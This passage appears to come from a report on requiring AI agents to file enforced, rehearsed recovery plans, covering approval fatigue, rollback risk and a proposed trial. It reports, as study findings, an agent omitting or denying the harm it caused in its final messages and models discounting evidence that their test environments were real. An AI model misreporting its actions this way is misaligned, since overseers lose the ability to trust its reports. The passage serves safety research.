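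This problem predates agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2012 study in which few people noticed or understood the permissions that apps requested at installation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues from a study of software practitioners that companies can't take a long record of approvals as a sign of trust, because habit and delivery pressure may explain it. The usual alternative is an AI reviewer, which isn't obviously better. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), it is often the only alternative that commercial agents offer, and the user may have little control over it.

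An attentive approver can prevent a lot of harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline simulations and ran five models through them. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, the models caused no harm in any of the 135 sessions, though this user never got tired and approved only what the task had asked for. Even so, one model, GPT-5.6-luna, completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence.

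A recovery plan can reduce the number of approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products, such as the coding agent Devin, in which the user approves a plan instead of each step. Nadia Khan approves the shop's migration once, rather than once for each of 412,000 rows. But a ten-line plan takes longer to read than a command, and a tired reviewer can skim it just as easily. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who became more likely to agree with every prompt, and found that asking less often helped only if the remaining prompts were the important ones.

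The objection holds for approvals but applies less to the rest of the plan. If Nadia approves the migration without reading the plan, the snapshot still exists and the gate still starts the rollback when a trigger fires. But she would miss a badly chosen trigger or a forgotten dependency. The shop can check whether she reads the plans by occasionally sending her one with a deliberate mistake.

### Unrehearsed plans, extra risk and delay

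A plan can meet the requirement without being usable. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a heading for back-out criteria with nothing usable under it, and GitLab had a backup procedure that produced no backups. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for rollback to be a tested procedure instead of an informal instruction to restore an earlier version. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends evaluating agents on whether they would have rolled back, with the permitted response time set in advance.

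If the gate rejects any plan whose last successful rehearsal is too old, rehearsal becomes ongoing work. An agent that takes 40 kinds of consequential action, each needing half an hour of rehearsal a month, would require 20 hours of rehearsal a month. Software can do most of this for database restores, but someone still has to investigate the failures. The organization should probably keep the full requirement for actions that could do enough harm to justify the rehearsal, and use simple limits for the rest.

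Rehearsed rollbacks could also make people careless. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) suggest that when recovery is easy and reliable, developers may weaken the checks before an action. The developers get a faster product with fewer prompts, while others bear the consequences of failures. This is still a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect in agents. The best-known parallel is from road safety. According to *Alignment Backfire* (2026), one study associated seat-belt laws with more aggressive driving that partly offset the protection. Bhatia and Neuman note that the effect is disputed even in road safety.

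A little arithmetic shows when it would matter. If agents make e harmful errors and rollback repairs a share r of them, the remaining harm is

e × (1 − r).

If rollback repairs 90% of errors, agents would have to make ten times as many before the harm returned to its old level. If it repairs only half, twice as many would be enough. The danger is greatest when people overestimate how much rollback repairs. If a team lets errors triple because it believes rollback repairs 90% of them, but it repairs only half, the harm will be 50% greater than before. Bhatia and Neuman propose that every rollback leave a permanent mark on the record of the agent that made it necessary, much as aviation records near misses. The shop could do this by counting each rollback against its error budget, even if no customer noticed.

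In an emergency, the system may not have time to write a plan. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so ten minutes of planning with the servers still trading would have cost $100 million. But Knight could have disconnected the servers without a plan and written one only for the rollback. A gate can likewise let an agent stop its own work or take a rehearsed step immediately, and require a new plan only for improvised repairs.

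Stopping can do harm too. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then deals with the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor halts everything, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to accept the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to give the user this choice before it halts. For urgent cases, the plan also has to state what happens if the user doesn't answer.

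### When the agent is wrong about the system

A plan is only as accurate as its author's beliefs, so an agent can't write a trigger for a danger it hasn't recognised. None of the replies above removes that problem. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents and, for most of them, also built a version without the hazard blamed in the original report, such as a test program connected to the live database. The five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Another model then read the logs of 164 harmful sessions and found that the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them the agent had already seen output that revealed it.

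In one of the incidents, a recovery plan would have looked convincing, because the agent copied the files before deleting the originals and the copies passed the user's check. But the files were iCloud placeholders, which stand in for documents stored elsewhere, so the copies didn't preserve the contents. Codex and Claude Code each lost the files in three out of three sessions.

Anthropic reported a related problem in September 2026. It found that models that had broken into real systems during security tests had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

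Warning the agent about the danger at the right moment reduced harm. On the incidents that the models repeated most often, they caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. When each tool output carried a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions and the other models in at most 62%. When the user's rule was repeated instead, the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. The shop's gate should therefore report what the dry run found, for example "this command will also change 9,000 orders", and not just remind the agent to stay within the customer table. This is harder for a gate than it was for the researchers, because they already knew each hazard and a gate has to detect it before giving a warning.

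### A trial that would settle the main question

The main question is whether an enforced recovery plan reduces the harm that remains after recovery by more than refusals alone would. A trial could assign each task at random to one of four groups:

| Group | Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Usual permissions | The agent works as it does now | The existing harm and cost |
| Written plan | The agent states the four fields, but nobody enforces them | Whether writing the plan makes the agent more careful |
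| Enforced plan | The gate checks the plan, requires a rehearsal and carries out the triggers | The effect of the full requirement |
| Matched refusals | The gate refuses and delays as many similar actions, without a plan | Whether refusing explains the benefit |

The incidents rebuilt by Wang and colleagues would be a good source of tasks, because almost all of them come with a harmless version for comparison. The trial should add faults that appear only some time after the action, and simulated customers who keep changing data in the meantime. Otherwise, it would test prevention but hardly recovery. Real people should act as approvers for several weeks, long enough to get bored.

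If a quarter of sessions ended in lasting harm under the usual permissions and enforced plans halved that rate, a trial would need about 150 sessions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the starting rate were 1%, as it might be in ordinary work, the trial would need about 4,700 per group. Both numbers assume independent sessions. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm and differences between models only 2%, so it is more important for the trial to include many different incidents than many models.

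The main outcome would be the share of sessions in which harm is still present after a fixed period, such as an hour. Software should determine this by inspecting the affected systems rather than relying on the agents' reports, because Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. For a running service, *Rebooting Microreboot* offers a usable definition of harm, which is a drop of more than 10% against the service's objectives lasting more than 30 seconds.

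Other outcomes would show what the requirement costs and which of the objections hold:

- tasks completed, total time taken and the delay before urgent repairs
- prompts per task, minutes people spend on them, and the share of deliberately faulty plans they approve in the first and last weeks
- rollbacks that succeed, rollbacks that were unnecessary, the time each one takes and the later work it destroys
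- harmful actions attempted, including those that a rollback repaired.

Several of these measures have precedents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured completed actions, blocked overreach, prompts and the time people spent intervening. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also asked evaluators to consider a repair's side effects and whether it would prevent the same harm from recurring. Researchers could test for extra risk-taking by telling only half of the developers that a rollback exists and comparing how strict each group makes the checks before an action.

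The requirement would pass if the enforced plans left less harm than the matched refusals and the agents finished about as many tasks. If the two groups did equally well, a simple veto would be cheaper. If unenforced plans worked as well as enforced ones, companies could skip the rehearsals. A follow-up could then remove one field at a time. Running the agents would cost little, since Wang and colleagues spent between $0.54 and $47 to put one model through their whole collection. Most of the money would go to the people who approve plans and respond to alerts.
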